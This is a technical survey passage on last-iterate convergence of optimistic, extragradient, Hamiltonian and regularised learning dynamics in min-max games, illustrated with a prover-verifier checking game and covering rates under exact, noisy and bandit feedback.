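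Popov had proved a more general exact result almost four decades earlier, in 1980. Orabona (2026) presents the proof in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* and observes that later researchers proved weaker results because few of them knew of it. Popov's theorem covers every smooth convex-concave problem that has an equilibrium, with or without convex constraints. If F is L-Lipschitz and η is below 1/(3L), the players converge to a single equilibrium, even if the game has many. In the checking game L = 2, so any η below 1/6 is small enough.

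The proof tracks the distance to an arbitrary equilibrium u. Write a(t) for ‖z(t) − z′(t−1)‖² and b(t) for ‖z′(t) − z(t)‖², which measure how far apart the two sequences are. Each step satisfies

‖z(t+1) − u‖² ≤ ‖z(t) − u‖² + ηL·a(t) − (1 − 2ηL)·a(t+1) − (1 − ηL)·b(t).

The term with a(t) comes from using an old gradient. When we sum the inequalities over all steps, each a(t) appears once with weight ηL and once, from the step before, with weight −(1 − 2ηL). The total weight is −(1 − 3ηL), which is negative exactly when η is below 1/(3L). The sums of a(t) and b(t) must then stay finite, so the players' movements shrink to zero. This can only happen near a pair that the update leaves unchanged, and every such pair is an equilibrium. Taking that pair as u in the inequality shows that the players cannot drift away from it again.

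Popov's theorem does not give a convergence rate. Wei and colleagues proved that the projected optimistic method converges exponentially fast with a constant step size in bilinear games whose permitted strategies form a polytope, a region with finitely many flat faces such as the checking game's square. This holds even if the equilibrium is not unique. They also showed that exponential convergence can fail when the region is not a polytope, by constructing a bilinear game in which it does.

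### Optimistic multiplicative weights

Players who choose among many actions often use multiplicative weights instead of gradient steps. The optimistic version multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of twice its current payoff minus its previous one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Convergence took longer to prove for this rule because small steps don't guarantee that the player is close to equilibrium, as they do with optimistic gradient updates. A probability close to zero changes very little per step, even if its action has become attractive.

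Daskalakis and Panageas proved last-iterate convergence in 2018 for matrix games with a unique equilibrium, using extremely small step sizes. Wei and colleagues kept the uniqueness assumption but allowed a constant step size and proved exponential convergence. Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues proved convergence for general convex-concave objectives in *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020), but only from starting points near the equilibrium. They also assumed that every action unused at equilibrium is strictly worse than the ones in use.

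Orabona's 2026 theorem removes all of these restrictions. The players converge to an equilibrium from any start that gives every action a positive probability, again for η below 1/(3L), though convergence can still be extremely slow. The new step in the proof, which Orabona found with help from ChatGPT, shows that a player has no reason to use an action whose probability goes to zero.

In *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*, Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018) similarly generalised extragradient by adding a trial step to mirror descent, the family of methods that includes gradient steps and multiplicative weights. They proved convergence for a class of problems that includes some that are not convex-concave. According to Orabona, one step of the proof seems to require a regularizer that is differentiable at the boundary. Entropy is not differentiable there, so the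 proof would not cover multiplicative weights.

Experiments do not clearly favour one optimistic method. Wei and colleagues found that the gradient version usually converged faster in matrix games. Lei and colleagues found it much more sensitive to its settings than the multiplicative weights version, which converged for every step size and starting point they tried.

### How optimism differs from momentum

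Nesterov's momentum is easy to confuse with extragradient because both measure a gradient at a look-ahead point. In the form that Daskalakis and colleagues tested, each player's look-ahead moves only its own parameters. In a bilinear game, a player's gradient depends only on its opponent's parameters, so this look-ahead doesn't change the gradient, and the method reduces to ordinary momentum. Extragradient works because its trial step moves both players, and each then responds to the other's trial position.

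Ordinary momentum has the opposite effect to the optimistic update when the players rotate around an equilibrium, because it keeps each player moving in an outdated direction. The optimistic update subtracts the old gradient, which is why Mokhtari and colleagues describe its extra term as "negative momentum". On the unconstrained objective xy, adding momentum with a coefficient of 0.5 to simultaneous steps of size h = 0.1 makes the squared distance from the equilibrium grow by about 9% per step instead of 1%.

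### Gradients and memory

Extragradient computes two gradients per player at each step, while the optimistic method computes one. Both store one extra vector per player, the same size as that player's parameters. Extragradient stores the original parameters while it computes gradients at the trial pair, and the optimistic method stores the previous gradient.

| Rule | Gradients per player per step | Extra storage per player | Squared-distance factor on xy at h = 0.1 | Step sizes that converge on xy |
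|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, simultaneous | 1 | none | 1.01 | none |
| Implicit | solves an inner problem | depends on the solver | 0.9901 | all |
| Extragradient | 2 | original parameters | 0.9901 | below 1 |
| Optimistic | 1 | previous gradient | 0.9899 | below 0.577 |

With a budget of 1,000 gradients per player at h = 0.1, extragradient reduces the distance in the checking game from 0.1 to about 0.008, and the optimistic method reduces it to 0.0006. The optimistic method is still faster when each method uses its best step size for xy. Extragradient then cuts the squared distance by a quarter for every two gradients, while the optimistic method eventually halves it with every gradient. Larger games rotate at several speeds at once, and no single step size suits all those speeds equally well. Random batches also add noise to every gradient.

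### Why both players must use the rule

If only the verifier uses extragradient and the prover takes plain steps, the verifier's trial step predicts the prover's next position, x̃ = x − hy, exactly. The verifier's update is therefore y⁺ = y + hx⁺, so the pair follows alternating GDA, which stays on its ellipse forever. The same happens if only the prover uses extragradient. Each player's extragradient step supplies half of the pull towards equilibrium, which is just enough to cancel the outward push of the plain steps.

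An optimistic verifier facing a plain prover does slightly worse. On xy, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1 + h⁴ per step. At h = 0.1, the pair ends up about 5% further away after 1,000 steps. A developer who controls only the verifier's training rule therefore cannot make the last iterate converge in this game by switching to either method.

The optimistic forecast also depends on how the players take turns. Daskalakis and colleagues explain that the benefit disappears if the opponent takes many steps between two of the player's gradients. Long separate rounds like those of Kirchner and colleagues have this problem. In the checking game, the verifier's gradient stays the same while the prover is frozen, so the optimistic correction is zero after the first step of the round. The remaining steps are plain gradient steps, whichever rule the developer has chosen.

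The optimistic method keeps its regret low against any opponent, so the regret-based guarantee for averages still applies when the opponent does not follow the rule. Wei and colleagues cite results showing that extragradient's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds against such an opponent. Extragradient also has to observe the payoffs twice in each round, which a developer can arrange in simulated training but a player in a real repeated game usually cannot.

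### Hamiltonian gradient descent

Another way to stop the rotation is to give both players a common quantity to minimise. Hamiltonian gradient descent takes ordinary gradient steps on

H(z) = ½‖F(z)‖²,

half the squared length of the joint gradient, which is zero exactly where neither player has a gradient to follow. According to *Stochastic Hamiltonian Gradient Methods for Smooth Games* (2020), Balduzzi and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Last-iterate convergence rates for min-max optimization*, gave the first convergence analysis. On xy, H is (x² + y²)/2, a round bowl with its lowest point at the equilibrium, so the players move straight towards the centre. In the checking game with a step size of 0.05, each step removes a fifth of the distance.

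The gradient of H is JᵀF, where J is the matrix of derivatives of F. Software for training neural networks can compute this product without building J, and according to Abernethy and colleagues, this takes as much computation as two gradient evaluations. They proved exponential last-iterate convergence for several kinds of game, including some in which neither player's objective is linear or strongly convex. Their main condition is that the interaction between the players is strong compared with the curvature of each player's own objective. For example, f(x) + 3L·xᵀy − g(y) meets this condition whenever f and g are convex with L-Lipschitz gradients.

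Each player has to act partly against its own interest. On the objective xy, the prover moves towards x = 0 to reduce the verifier's gradient, even if it could fool the verifier more often by moving the other way. This is acceptable when one developer trains both models, but a self-interested player would not follow the rule.

More seriously, a point where the gradient is zero need not be an equilibrium. Abernethy and colleagues assume that it is, which holds in convex-concave games but only in some others. Suppose a single player minimises −x²/2. The point x = 0 is the worst possible choice, but H = x²/2 is smallest there, so Hamiltonian descent converges to it. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) raises the same objection to consensus optimisation, a related method that follows F + λJᵀF, the ordinary gradient plus λ times the gradient of H. Here consensus optimisation also converges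 to the worst point if λ is greater than 1 and the steps are small enough. With small steps, extragradient and optimistic methods move away from that point, as plain gradient descent does.

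## How fast the last iterate converges

With extragradient and optimistic updates, the last iterate converges to an equilibrium in every smooth convex-concave game that has one, but it can take far more steps than the average to reach the same accuracy. Ignoring constant factors, extragradient needs about 100 steps for its average to reach an accuracy of 0.01 and about 10,000 for its last iterate. Other methods remove this difference when the players see exact gradients, but the difference remains when each player sees only the results of its own sampled actions.

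### Why extragradient's last iterate is slower

The game f(x, y) = νxy shows where the difference comes from. Here ν > 0 scales the payoff, and x and y are unconstrained. An extragradient step of size η multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 − h² + h⁴, as before, but now h = ην. We measure accuracy by the length of the joint gradient, which is ν times the distance from equilibrium.

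The players converge quickly when ν is large. If ν is tiny, they barely move, but the gradient is still short because its length is ν times their distance from the equilibrium. The worst case lies in between, near ν = 1/(η√T). There, after T steps, the players are still at about 61% of their starting distance D, so the gradient's length is about 0.61D/(η√T).

The average does better because its errors cancel. Each step moves the pair by −η times the gradient at the trial pair, so the mean of those gradients over T steps is (z(0) − z(T))/(ηT). In a bilinear game, this mean gradient is also the gradient at the mean of the trial pairs. Its length is at most 2D/(ηT) because the players are never further from equilibrium than when they started.

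With η = 0.5 and D = 1, the worst game for the last iterate after 100 steps has ν = 0.2. The last iterate's gradient in that game has length 0.12, while the average's is at most 0.04 in every such game. After 10,000 steps, the worst game has ν = 0.02, where the last iterate's gradient has length 0.012, while the average's is at most 0.0004 in every such game. The worst game changes with the length of the run. In the game with ν = 0.2, the last iterate's gradient after 10,000 steps is below 10⁻²⁰, far smaller than the average's.

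Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, proved that a whole class of methods has this limit. For each T there is a bilinear game in which the last iterate's duality gap is at least

LD²/(k√(20T)),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the joint gradient and k = 2 for extragradient. Because the players have no limits, this gap counts only deviations to points within a distance D of the equilibrium. The same rate holds for the gradient's length.

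Methods in this class compute each pair from the previous one by the same fixed rule. In a bilinear game, that rule must be a polynomial of degree at most k in the game's matrix, and it must lead to the equilibrium whenever the matrix is invertible. The class includes extragradient with a constant step size and versions with several trial steps. The theorem does not cover averaging, because the weight of the newest iterate in an average changes over time. Shrinking extragradient's steps during training also changes the rule, but Golowich and colleagues showed that this doesn't improve the rate. *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis, 2020) extended the lower bound to rules that use several past iterates, including the optimistic method.

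The matching upper bound for extragradient starts from the contraction in the previous section. Each step lowers the squared distance to equilibrium by at least η²(1 − η²L²) times the squared length of the gradient. The total decrease cannot exceed D², so at least one of the first T iterates has a gradient of length at most

D/(η√(T(1 − η²L²))).

This bounds the best iterate. For the last iterate, we also need to know that the gradient does not grow much afterwards. Golowich and colleagues proved this in 2020 under the extra assumption that the derivatives of F are Lipschitz too. *Extragradient Method* later removed that assumption. The paper's rate of 1/K after K steps is for the squared length of the gradient, so the rate for the length itself is still 1/√K.

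### Limits on the strategies, and faster methods

Most games limit the players' strategies, which makes the gradient's length the wrong measure because it can be nonzero at equilibrium. In the version of the checking game where flaw B is crude, both players end up at a limit, and their gradients still point past it at equilibrium. *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Learning in Multi-Player Games* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022) instead uses the tangent residual, the length of the part of the gradient step that the limits do not block.

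For example, in the original checking game at x = 0.3 and y = 0.5, the gradient step points along (−1, 0.6), and the full gradient has length 1.17. The verifier is already at its upper limit, so only the prover can move, and the tangent residual is 1.

Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng proved that the tangent residual never rises under extragradient, using a computer search to write the required inequality as a sum of squares. The duality gap, the gradient norm and the distance between successive iterates can all rise, even in bilinear games, which made earlier proofs difficult. They also proved a 1/√T rate for the duality gap of the last iterate in every smooth monotone game with convex constraints. A slightly modified residual gives the same rate for the optimistic method. Both results use constant step sizes.

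Anchored methods converge faster. They pull each step slightly back towards the starting pair, and the pull weakens as training goes on. Because their update rule changes at every step, the lower bound does not cover them. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several groups used anchoring from 2020 onwards to speed up extragradient and the optimistic method to a last-iterate rate of 1/T. No method that uses only gradients can improve on 1/T across all smooth convex-concave games.

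### Rates for every game and rates for one game

The optimistic method converges exponentially fast in the checking game, but its guaranteed rate is 1/√T. The guaranteed rate is what Cai and colleagues call uniform, meaning that one constant works for every game of a given size with payoffs in a fixed range. A bound whose constant depends on the individual game can shrink much faster, as it does in the checking game, but the constant may be enormous.

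In the game νxy with η = 0.5 and ν = 0.001, extragradient converges exponentially but takes about four million steps to reduce the squared distance by a factor of e. The exponential rate that Wei and colleagues proved for the optimistic gradient method in bilinear games can also be very slow, because its contraction factor can be arbitrarily close to 1.

The known constants are worse for optimistic multiplicative weights. The exponential bound for this method applies to games with a unique equilibrium, and its time scale grows at least as fast as e^(1/δ), where δ is the smallest nonzero probability the equilibrium gives to any action. The value of e^(1/δ) is about 22,000 when δ is 0.1 and about 10⁴³ when δ is 0.01.

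Two results from 2026 extend the exponential rates, but the constants still depend on the game. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, prove exponential rates for a family of optimistic rules in a class of games that includes every zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, whether or not it is unique. They also prove that the same rules without optimism move away from equilibrium exponentially fast within any bounded region. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, study a version of multiplicative weights with a very long trial step and a short final step. In their experiments, this method was competitive with the optimistic gradient method.

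### A small game with a late failure

For optimistic multiplicative weights, no uniform rate exists for the last iterate at all. Cai and colleagues proved this in 2024 with a game of two actions per player. The row player wants a low payoff and the column player a high one:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

Let a be the probability of row 1 and b that of column 1. Row 1 costs 1/2 + δb on average and row 2 costs 1 − b. Column 1 earns a(1/2 + δ) and column 2 earns 1 − a/2. Both players are indifferent when

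a = 1/(1 + δ), b = 1/(2(1 + δ)),

so this is the equilibrium. The row player uses row 2 only about a δ share of the time.

With δ = 0.01, a step size of 0.1, and both players starting from even mixes, column 2 has a much higher payoff at first, so b falls to about 0.08. Row 1 then gives the lower loss, and a rises towards 1. The duality gap is below 0.01 by step 150 and stays there until about step 2,600. A developer watching the gap during those 2,400 steps would conclude that training had converged.

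During this time, column 1 earns only about δ more per step than column 2, so b recovers very slowly. Row 1 does better than row 2 by up to 0.4 per step, and multiplicative weights adds up these differences. When b finally passes its equilibrium value, row 2 becomes the better choice, but row 1's accumulated lead is so large that the row player hardly reacts for thousands of steps. b keeps rising, and at step 5,000 it is about 0.91, while a is still almost 1 and the duality gap is about 0.42.

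With a smaller δ, the same failure comes later and is just as large. The 2024 theorem states that for every sufficiently small δ, some step of order at least 1/δ has a duality gap above a fixed constant. So for any run length, some game has its failure near the end, and no single convergence rate can hold for all the games, although the players eventually converge in each one.

The failure also lasts a long time. Cai and colleagues (2025) showed that the gap stays above a constant for about 1/δ steps, starting after at most order (1/δ) log(1/δ) steps. A step drawn at random from the run therefore has a good chance of falling in this period, which explains the 1/log T limit on the random iterate mentioned in the first section.

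The best iterate avoids this problem because the players reach good strategies before the failure. In two-by-two games with a fully mixed equilibrium, they quickly reach a pair with a gap of at most order δ. Over a longer run, the mean gap is at most a constant times T^(−1/4)δ^(−1/2). The best iterate's gap is at most the smaller of these two bounds. The first bound is at most order T^(−1/6) when δ is below T^(−1/6), and the second is otherwise, so the best iterate achieves the T^(−1/6) rate for any δ.

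The optimistic gradient method (OGDA) does not fail this way. It stores the current strategy instead of a running total, and the limit at a = 1 stops the row player from building up a lead. When b passes its equilibrium value, a starts to fall at once, and column 1 loses its advantage after a has fallen by only about δ. In this game b then overshoots by roughly 0.01 instead of 0.42. OGDA's last, random and best iterates all have a uniform rate of 1/√T.

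The running total causes the problem even when a squared penalty replaces entropy. An optimistic rule with this penalty would be the same as OGDA if the strategies were unconstrained, but under constraints a randomly chosen iterate has no uniform convergence rate.

### Turning averages into last iterates

The average of optimistic multiplicative weights converges at a rate of 1/T, so the players could use the average at every step. They would then see gradients for the averaged strategies, but the learning rule requires gradients for the strategies being averaged. Cai, Luo and colleagues found that the players can recover the missing gradients by subtraction.

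Each player runs the learning rule privately. At step t the rule proposes a strategy x(t), but the player uses the mean x̄(t) of all proposals so far and observes a gradient ū(t). If the opponent does the same, and if payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, ū(t) is the mean of the gradients u(1), …, u(t) that the proposals would have produced. The player already knows all but the last of these, so it computes

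u(t) = t·ū(t) − [u(1) + … + u(t−1)]

and gives the result to the learning rule. The proposals are then exactly those of an ordinary run, and the strategies in use are exactly its averages. Neither player needs to see the other's strategy.

For example, in the checking game the prover's gradient is 2y. Suppose the verifier first proposes y = 0.2 and then y = −0.1, so it uses 0.2 and then 0.05. The prover observes gradients of 0.4 and then 0.1. It computes 2 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2, the gradient for the verifier's unused proposal of −0.1.

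With optimistic multiplicative weights inside, the duality gap of the strategies in use is at most

(log d₁ + log d₂)/(ηT)

at every step T, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of actions and η is at most 1/2. In the game above, with the same step size of 0.1, the gap at step 5,000 is at most 0.003 for every δ, although the private proposals still have a gap of about 0.42 when δ is 0.01.

This guarantee holds at every step. Cai, Luo and colleagues point out that a guarantee for one step chosen in advance is easy to obtain, because the players can run any low-regret rule and switch to its average at that step. A developer who deploys only the final strategy could do the same.

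The subtraction fails when the gradient is not linear in y. Suppose a player's gradient is y² instead of 2y, and the opponent proposes y = 1 and then y = −1. The opponent uses the running averages, 1 and then 0, so the player observes gradients of 1 and then 0. It computes 2 × 0 − 1 = −1, but the correct gradient is +1, so the player would move in the wrong direction. Such errors can grow during training because the formula multiplies the observed gradient by t.

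Payoffs are not linear in the weights of a neural network, so two networks trained this way would receive incorrect gradients. Even with correct gradients, the final model would only be an average of weights. The payoff is linear in the probabilities of a mixture of models, but then the "last iterate" is itself a mixture. The analysis also excludes general convex-concave games, where extragradient still works.

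With exact gradients, the main uniform rates are as follows.

| Setting | Method | Notion | Rate for the duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth convex-concave games | Extragradient, OGDA | Average | 1/T |
| Smooth convex-concave games | Extragradient, OGDA | Last | 1/√T, and no faster |
| Smooth convex-concave games | Anchored versions | Last | 1/T |
| Matrix games | Optimistic multiplicative weights | Average | (log d)/T |
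| Matrix games | Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last | none |
| Matrix games | Optimistic multiplicative weights | Random | no faster than 1/log T |
| Two-by-two games, fully mixed equilibrium | Optimistic multiplicative weights | Best | T^(−1/6) |
| Matrix games | The same rule with the subtraction above | Last | (log d)/T |

### Noisy gradients

Noise from random batches can stop extragradient from converging. In the game xy, suppose every measured gradient has independent noise with mean zero and expected squared length σ², counting both players. An extragradient step of size h then turns an expected squared distance E into

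(1 − h² + h⁴)E + h²(1 + h²)σ².

The pull towards equilibrium and the noise both scale with h². The squared distance therefore levels off at σ²(1 + h²)/(1 − h²), which is about σ² for any small step. With σ = 0.1, the players typically end up about 0.1 from equilibrium, whether h is 0.05 or 0.005. Smaller steps only make them take longer to reach that distance, and gradually shrinking the steps doesn't bring them any closer.

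A trial step longer than the final step fixes this. With a trial step of size g and a final step of size h, the squared distance becomes

(1 − 2gh + h² + g²h²)E + h²(1 + g²)σ².

The pull is now proportional to h and the noise is still proportional to h², so a smaller final step reduces the error. With g = 0.5, the squared distance levels off at 0.067σ² for h = 0.05 and at 0.0063σ² for h = 0.005. If h shrinks as 2/t while g stays fixed, the squared distance eventually falls as about 5σ²/t. Fasoulakis and colleagues cite 2020 work by Hsieh and colleagues that successfully used separate step sizes under noise.

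That schedule relies on the strength of the rotation in this particular game. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) sketch a schedule for general monotone games in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. It uses plain gradient steps with a penalty that pulls the players towards a fixed point. The penalty's strength shrinks as t^(−1/4) and the step size as t^(−3/4).

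Their product is proportional to 1/t and sets how fast old errors fade, while each step adds squared noise of order t^(−3/2). Balancing these two effects gives a squared gradient of order t^(−1/2), so the gradient's length falls as t^(−1/4). The remaining penalty adds an error that is also of order t^(−1/4). This sketch assumes the noise has bounded variance and the players' choices are unconstrained.

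### Learning from sampled payoffs

Players often have even less information. Under bandit feedback, each player draws one action from its mixed strategy and sees only the payoff. With standard low-regret rules, the average still converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) after t rounds. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proved that the last iterate cannot match this rate if the players do not see each other's actions.

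The reason is that a player close to equilibrium gives its opponent little to learn from. In the checking game, a verifier that tosses a fair coin catches both flaws equally often, so the prover's results carry no information about which flaw is better. The proof uses a similar game whose average losses for the row player are

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

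The column player's equilibrium strategy is an even mix for every ε. The row player's equilibrium strategy depends on ε, so if the row player cannot distinguish ε from −ε, its error is of order ε. When the column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/2 + s, ε changes the row player's average loss by only 2sε, so the evidence about ε after t rounds is of order t·s²ε².

If the duality gap must stay below g in every round, s can be at most of order g. The row player must also detect values of ε of order g, which requires t·g⁴ to be at least a constant, so the gap cannot fall faster than t^(−1/4). If only the expected gap matters, the column player can explore with a large s in a fraction g of the rounds. The evidence is then of order t·g³ instead of t·g⁴, so the expected gap cannot fall faster than t^(−1/3).

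The players can reach the t^(−1/3) rate if they share a random number that tells both of them when to explore. Without such coordination, the proven rates improved gradually. Cai, Luo and colleagues reached t^(−1/5) with their subtraction method, which repeats the strategy of stage k about k⁴ times to estimate its gradient accurately. The first k stages take about k⁵ rounds in total and leave a gap of about 1/k.

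The 2026 method of Fiegel and colleagues converges at a rate of t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, with high probability at every round, and needs no shared random number. The usual estimate of an action's loss divides the observed loss by the action's probability, so rare actions produce huge estimates. Their method adds a penalty, the negative sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities, to stop any probability from shrinking too fast.

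*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same rate for bilinear games over general convex sets. In its setting, players see the exact payoff of their mixed strategies instead of the payoff of one sampled pair of actions, so the two results are not directly comparable.

The barrier disappears when players see each other's actions, because they can then estimate every entry of the payoff matrix. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) achieved a last-iterate rate of t^(−1/2) with high probability. Their players change strategy only about log t times in t rounds, each time by solving an estimated game with a similar logarithmic penalty. The main difficulty was that evaluating one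 pair of strategies requires data on other pairs, which may be very bad, so the players cannot simply stop using actions that look poor.

The bound of Hait and colleagues scales as d²/√t, where d is the number of actions per player and t is the number of rounds. Zhang reduced this to √(d/t), which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. With ten actions per player, the new bound guarantees the same accuracy in about one-thousandth as many rounds.

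The table shows what these rates mean for a target gap of 0.01, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

| What each player sees | Best last-iterate rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | 1/t | 100 |
| Sampled payoffs and the opponent's actions | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Sampled payoffs only, gap small in expectation | t^(−1/3) | 1,000,000 |
| Sampled payoffs only, gap small with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 100,000,000 |

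A developer who trains a prover and a verifier together can avoid the slowest rates in a game with few actions by recording what both players do. In the checking game, the developer would log which flaw the prover planted, which flaw the verifier looked for, and whether the solution passed.

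## Regularisation that pulls the players toward a fixed point

Regularisation changes the game itself by penalising each player for moving away from a reference strategy, whereas extragradient and optimistic updates change only how the players update their strategies. With a strong enough penalty, even plain gradient steps converge, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which usually differs from that of the original.

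### Contraction and bias in the checking game

Let a be the prover's reference strategy, b the verifier's, and τ the strength of the penalty. The checking game becomes

f_τ(x, y) = 2xy + (τ/2)(x − a)² − (τ/2)(y − b)².

As in the earlier version of this game, where both references were fair coins, the penalty pulls the players inward while the rotation pushes them outward. A plain simultaneous step of size η multiplies the squared distance from the new equilibrium (x*, y*) by

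(1 − ητ)² + 4η².

With η = 0.05 and τ = 1, the factor is 0.9125, so the distance halves about every 15 steps. With τ = 0.1, the factor is 1.000025, and the players still spiral outward, taking about 55,000 steps to double their distance. The factor is below 1 only when η is less than 2τ/(τ² + 4), which is about 0.0499 for τ = 0.1. The players converge fastest when η is half that limit, where the factor is 4/(4 + τ²).

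To find the new equilibrium we set both gradients to zero, which gives

y* = (τ²b + 2τa)/(τ² + 4).

If the verifier's reference strategy is to look for flaw A with probability q = 0.7 (b = 0.2) and the prover's is a fair coin (a = 0), then y* = 0.2/(1 + 4/τ²), which is 0.04 at τ = 1. In the worst case, the verifier is then fooled 54% of the time even after perfect convergence, compared with 50% at the original equilibrium.

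| τ | Step sizes that converge | Steps to cut the distance tenfold, at the best step size | Worst-case fooled rate at the new equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 0.5 | 7 | 60% |
| 1 | below 0.4 | 21 | 54% |
| 0.5 | below 0.235 | 76 | 51.2% |
| 0.1 | below 0.0499 | 1,845 | 50.05% |

When τ is small, halving it cuts the excess over 50% to about a quarter and makes training about four times as long.

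The prover's reference can distort the verifier's strategy more than the verifier's own reference does. With the two references swapped (a = 0.2, b = 0), the verifier's worst-case rate is 58% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 0.1. The penalty makes the prover plant A slightly too often, and the verifier favours A in response. Penalising only the verifier avoids this problem in this game. An unpenalised prover stops moving only when both flaws work equally well, which requires y = 0. For any τ below 5, the verifier with b = 0.2 therefore ends up choosing A and B with equal probability, and the bias appears only in the prover's strategy. Convergence is slower, with a long-run factor of about 0.96 per step for η = 0.05 and τ = 1.

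### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied a general method of this kind, magnetic mirror descent. They call the reference strategy a magnet. With squared distances and no limits on the strategies, a step with magnet m is

z(t+1) = [z(t) + ητm − ηF(z(t))]/(1 + ητ).

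The method evaluates the game's gradient at the old pair but the penalty at the new one, which makes it slightly more stable than a plain step on the penalised game. In the checking game its factor is (1 + 4η²)/(1 + ητ)². At η = 0.05 and τ = 0.1 this is 0.999975, just below 1, so the players converge, though plain steps with the same settings narrowly fail to.

The convergence theorem covers every monotone game whose joint gradient is L-Lipschitz. Under mild technical conditions, if η is at most τ/L², each step multiplies the squared distance to the penalised equilibrium by at most 1/(1 + ητ). The checking game has L = 2, so τ = 0.1 allows steps of up to 0.025, and at that size the true factor equals the bound. Each step computes one gradient per player. With τ = 0, the method reduces to projected gradient descent-ascent and the guarantee no longer holds.

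For a player choosing among many actions, the usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(π, m) is the average of log(π/m) over actions drawn from π, and it is zero when the two strategies agree. The update then multiplies three things together and rescales the result to add up to 1:

π(t+1) ∝ [π(t) · m^(ητ) · e^(ηq(t))]^(1/(1 + ητ)),

where q(t) lists the actions' current payoffs. Because the outer exponent is below 1, old payoffs fade. With a uniform magnet and a uniform start, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities can never exceed their largest payoff difference divided by τ. Optimistic multiplicative weights has no such ceiling, which is how the row player in the previous section built up a lead that took thousands of steps to undo.

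With a uniform magnet, the players converge to a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its payoff divided by τ, so players still make mistakes, but rarely ones that greatly reduce their payoff.

### Removing the bias

One remedy is to weaken the penalty during training, but not too quickly. Suppose both references in the checking game are fair coins, so that the equilibrium does not move and only speed matters. If τ shrinks as 1/t, the pull fades so quickly that plain simultaneous steps of any common size always leave the players at more than 80% of their starting distance. If τ shrinks as 1/√t, the players converge, but after 10,000 steps they are still at about 30% of the starting distance. A penalty that shrinks as t^(−1/4) still provides ample contraction, and the bias remaining after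 10,000 steps is roughly that of τ = 0.1. Fiegel and colleagues reduce the penalty at this same rate in their schedule for noisy gradients.

The alternative is to keep τ fixed and move the reference. The players solve the penalised game, make its equilibrium their new reference, and repeat. If m is the current reference, that equilibrium satisfies

z* = m − (1/τ)F(z*),

which is the implicit step described earlier, with step size 1/τ. So moving the reference is the proximal point method under another name. In the checking game each move divides the squared distance between the reference and the original equilibrium by 1 + 4/τ², or by 5 at τ = 1.

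When the references start at a = 0 and b = 0.2, the verifier's worst-case rate after each of the first five moves is 54%, 52.4%, 51.8%, 50.2% and 50.3%. The rate rises slightly at the end because the pair still rotates as it converges. If the players take 21 steps on each penalised game, which removes nine-tenths of the distance to that game's equilibrium, they come within 0.01 of the original equilibrium after about 105 steps. A fixed penalty weak enough for comparable accuracy takes well over a thousand steps.

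Moving the reference too often removes the benefit of the penalty. If the reference moves to the current pair after every step, the penalty's gradient is zero at the start of each step, and magnetic mirror descent becomes plain gradient descent-ascent with a slightly smaller step.

Sokota and colleagues tested both remedies on four small games with hidden information, including two simplified versions of poker, and measured how much a best-responding opponent could gain. The last iterate improved under both remedies. It matched or beat counterfactual regret minimization, a standard solver for such games, but an improved version of that solver performed best. They did not prove that either remedy reaches the original equilibrium.

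Sokota and colleagues also trained neural networks on two larger board games and estimated the worst case by training a new opponent against the finished policies for 10 million steps. Magnetic mirror descent produced policies that were much harder to exploit than those of two common alternatives. One of these, PPO, did not reliably become harder to exploit between 1 million and 10 million training steps. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because they tuned the penalty and step size for their own method and left the other two at default settings.

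### Games that are not zero-sum

In zero-sum bilinear games, a penalty that makes each player's objective strongly concave in that player's own strategy also makes the game strongly monotone, so gradient methods converge exponentially fast. This is a common argument for regularisation, but it can fail in games that are not zero-sum, where strong concavity in each player's own strategy does not guarantee strong monotonicity.

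Let player 1 choose x to maximise xᵀAy and player 2 choose y to maximise xᵀBy, each with a quadratic penalty of strength τ. The joint gradient field, with signs chosen so that both players move against it, is

F(z) = (−Ay + τ(x − a), −Bᵀx + τ(y − b)).

Take two pairs of strategies that differ by u in player 1's part and by v in player 2's. Then

⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ = τ(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) − uᵀ(A + B)v.

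The spectral norm ‖A + B‖ is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so the last term is at most ‖A + B‖·‖u‖·‖v‖. Since ‖u‖·‖v‖ is at most half of ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², we get

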